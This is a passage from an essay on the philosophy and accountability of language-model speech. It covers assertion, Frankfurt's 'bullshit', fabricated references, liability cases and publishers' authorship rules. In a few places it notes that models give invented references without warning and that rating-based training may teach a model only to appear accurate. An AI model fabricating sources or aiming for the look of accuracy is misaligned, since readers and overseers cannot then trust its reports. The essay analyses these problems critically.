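Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for assertion. The speaker's outputs must have the function of describing the world, and the people the speaker deals with must be able to sanction it. They argue that a model straight from pretraining fails the first requirement. A model fine-tuned for correctness may meet it, but people still cannot sanction the model.

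Williams and Bayne explain that sanctions, in this argument, require people to keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker to be sensitive to this, and the loss of credibility to be bad for the speaker. People do learn which chatbots are reliable, and training on human ratings may make a model sensitive to their judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current models are conscious or care about anything, so losing credibility cannot be bad for them. They imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses of a button for reporting wrong readings. It responds to complaints, but it seems odd to say that anyone has punished it.

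Williams and Bayne reply that assertion comes in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today is not yet making a full assertion, but she comes close. They call current chatbots "proto-asserters" for similar reasons. The thermometer does not qualify because it cannot explain its readings or switch between stating and pretending. Marsili, another philosopher of language, also thinks that machine output satisfies different conceptions of assertion to different degrees. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that model outputs have even literal meaning. They argue that literal meaning requires certain intentions behind the words, and that models cannot plausibly have these intentions.

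A reader deciding whether to believe a footnote doesn't need to settle most of this dispute. If the footnote leads her to a real article that supports the claim, she can learn from the article even if the model asserted nothing. The thermometer's inability to care about being wrong is also less of a problem for her than for a theory of assertion, because she only needs its readings to improve after people complain. The important questions about a language model are who can correct it and who decides which of its answers were wrong.

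### Speech that is indifferent to truth

Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher, used the word "bullshit" for speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. A liar tries to hide the truth, whereas a bullshitter pays no attention to it. Michael Townsen Hicks and two colleagues applied the idea to ChatGPT in 2024. They restated it for general readers in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. Their argument has roughly these steps:

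1. Speech is bullshit if its source is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. ChatGPT's purpose is to produce convincing, humanlike text, and nothing in the process checks whether the text is true.
3. ChatGPT cannot care about anything, including truth.
4. Its output is therefore bullshit, even when it is true.

The last point applies fairly well to references a model writes from memory. If the model correctly guesses the fourth author of an obscure paper, it has no better grounds for that guess than for a wrong one.

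Step 3 does not establish much on its own. Hicks and colleagues admit that rocks cannot care about truth either, but add that rocks do not produce text. A railway timetable is text and cannot care about truth, yet we would not call it bullshit if the railway took trouble to get the times right. The argument therefore depends mostly on step 2.

Step 2 is a reasonable description of pretraining, but developers can reward accuracy afterwards. Butlin and Viebahn allow that such training may give a model's outputs a descriptive function. The agents that Zhang and colleagues rewarded for supported statements gathered more evidence. Williams and Bayne also cite Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found patterns of internal activity in two of Meta's LLaMA models that tracked whether statements were true. When Marks and Tegmark shifted these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and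 true ones as false. This shows that the models were using the information, which is hard to reconcile with complete indifference to truth.

Hicks and colleagues could reply that developers often reward models for whatever judges like, and judges seldom open the sources. Such training may teach a model only to look accurate. The charge of bullshit is therefore stronger against some models than others, and it may be fair when applied to a model's page numbers but not to its arithmetic.

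Writers also disagree about whether "bullshit" is a useful word here. Routledge, in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that it is counterproductive in education and obscures ways of reducing harm. Hicks and colleagues prefer it to "hallucination" partly because they worry that treating a program as an agent may shift blame away from its users and programmers. The worry is sensible, but calling a program a bullshitter can also make it sound like an agent.

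### The author, the company and the model

In 2013 the philosopher Philip Nickel compared artificial speech to that of an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She does the talking, but he is responsible for what she says. Nickel concluded that responsibility for a machine's speech lies with people, with companies, or "with nobody at all". Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no equivalent of the father, because nobody has read or endorsed the sentence it produces. If they are right, people have to decide who should be responsible.

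| Candidate | What it could check | What it would lose | Who could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author who signs | Every source, given enough time | Reputation, money, sometimes a job or licence | Editors, employers, courts and readers |
| The company that deploys the model | Logs, and error rates across many answers | Customers, damages, fines | Courts, regulators and large customers, but seldom a single reader |
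| The model | Any source its tools can open | Users, though it may not care | Mainly its developer, through retraining |

Medical journals hold the author responsible. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many of them follow, requires every author to agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. In 2023 it added that chatbots cannot be authors because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy and integrity. It also told human authors to make sure quoted material has full citations. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, took the same position on authorship that year. COPE pointed out that a program cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright because it has no legal standing.

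*Misleading AI guidance in psychological publishing* argues that some publishers' policies have sensible aims but rest on oversimplified claims about language models. The ban on listing a model as an author does not depend on such claims, because even a model that understood every source perfectly would be a poor choice of author if no editor could hold it to account.

*Authorship Without Writing*, by Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, compares researchers who use a model to senior authors, who may direct a project and vouch for it without drafting the paper. The comparison is helpful, but it leaves researchers with serious responsibilities. Ratti (2018), in *Epistemic Trust*, holds senior co-authors responsible for a dishonest colleague's misconduct if they trusted that colleague blindly. Because junior colleagues risk their careers by inventing data and a model faces no such risk, researchers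 should check a model's references more carefully than a colleague's.

Checking a model's citations may take more time than the model saved. At half an hour each, the 30 references in an average arXiv paper would take 15 hours. When someone asks a chatbot a question for her own use, there is no author to answer for the citations, except perhaps herself.

The company is then the obvious candidate, and a small Canadian case shows how it can be held liable. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot made a quotation error, telling him he could claim the discount after travelling while linking to a page that said he could not. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him, and that he could have followed the link. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected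 both arguments and awarded him about C$650 in damages. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. The chatbot may not have been a large language model, but the ruling did not depend on how it worked.

OpenAI, by contrast, won a defamation case brought by the radio host Mark Walters in a Georgia court in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI partly because it had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong and the journalist had soon realised that the accusation was untrue. The two cases do not conflict, because defamation law has its own requirements. But they suggest that it is easier to hold a company responsible for statements about its own fares than for what its general-purpose chatbot says about the world.

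Companies can also detect faults that their users cannot see. *The attribution crisis in LLM search results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used about 14,000 logs of real conversations to study models with web access, and found that they often answered without crediting pages they had read. Readers cannot detect these omissions from the answer alone, so someone has to examine the logs.

Developers have also published standards for their models. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to express no more and no less confidence than it has, to be honest about what it did and did not do, and to work carefully even if nobody will check. When Claude helps a journalist, it should find sources and check facts as an exemplary journalist would. In its Model Spec, OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer,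 a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. An invented reference given without any warning would rank last, yet many of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticised would score it no worse than "I don't know".

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but they do not prove that the models behave that way. Publishing them is not accountability in Bovens's sense, though it gives outside testers a standard to hold the companies to.

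The model itself can have a track record. A reader who knows which models fabricate the most biomedical references can avoid those models, much as she would avoid a careless author. Retraining can also correct a fault for every user at once, which punishing an author cannot do. But a scholar's reputation can follow her for decades, whereas a company may replace a model within months, and the new version may be worse at citing. Because the company also decides whether to retrain the model, holding the model accountable in practice mostly means putting pressure on the company.

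For a signed text, the author is the best person to hold responsible, because editors and readers can find her and she chose to publish it. For an unsigned answer, the company should usually be responsible, because it has the logs and can change the model. Dividing responsibility this way would still leave gaps. Someone who publishes anonymously with an openly available model may be as hard to trace as the imaginary machine's owner.

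### Placing a claim among its sources

In their February 2026 letter in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Radu and Rocher argue that a careless citation can credit an idea to the wrong person and reveal that the writer does not know the field. They say scholars already cite research led by women less than comparable research led by men. They also say newcomers and people from underrepresented groups tend to produce more breakthroughs, but established researchers who follow up the work get more of the citations. A model that favours famous papers could make this worse.

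Models may also lack the knowledge needed to place a claim properly. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, draw on a 2014 study in which gravitational wave physicists explained why they ignored a paper from the fringe of their subject. Their decisions depended largely on tacit knowledge, built up mostly by talking to other experts in closed groups. Little of this talk reaches the published texts from which models learn.

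The best case against Radu and Rocher starts from their own evidence. Human scholars, without help from language models, created the unfair citation pattern that Radu and Rocher describe. A model that can search could look for the earliest statement of an idea instead of the best-known one, and could read far more little-known papers than any scholar has time for. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who used models cited works with slightly less citation impact, which is compatible with models finding lesser-known work. Tacit knowledge helps experts ignore bad papers, but it may also lead a closed group to ignore a good paper by an outsider.

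Their opponents can also argue that taking responsibility for a claim is separate from the work of placing it. A researcher could let a model propose the history of an idea, read the main sources herself and sign the result. Radu and Rocher do not clearly rule this out, since they accept that researchers will use generated text and ask only that those researchers answer for it.

Their view that nobody should leave the responsibility to a model is therefore much stronger than any claim that models will always be bad at the work. Caution about the work is also justified for now, because models favour famous papers when they cite from memory, and Epoch's research tasks showed that even recent models struggle to pick out the most important findings. Researchers could test this directly by giving models and specialists the same set of ideas with disputed origins and counting how often each found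 the person later authors had forgotten to cite.
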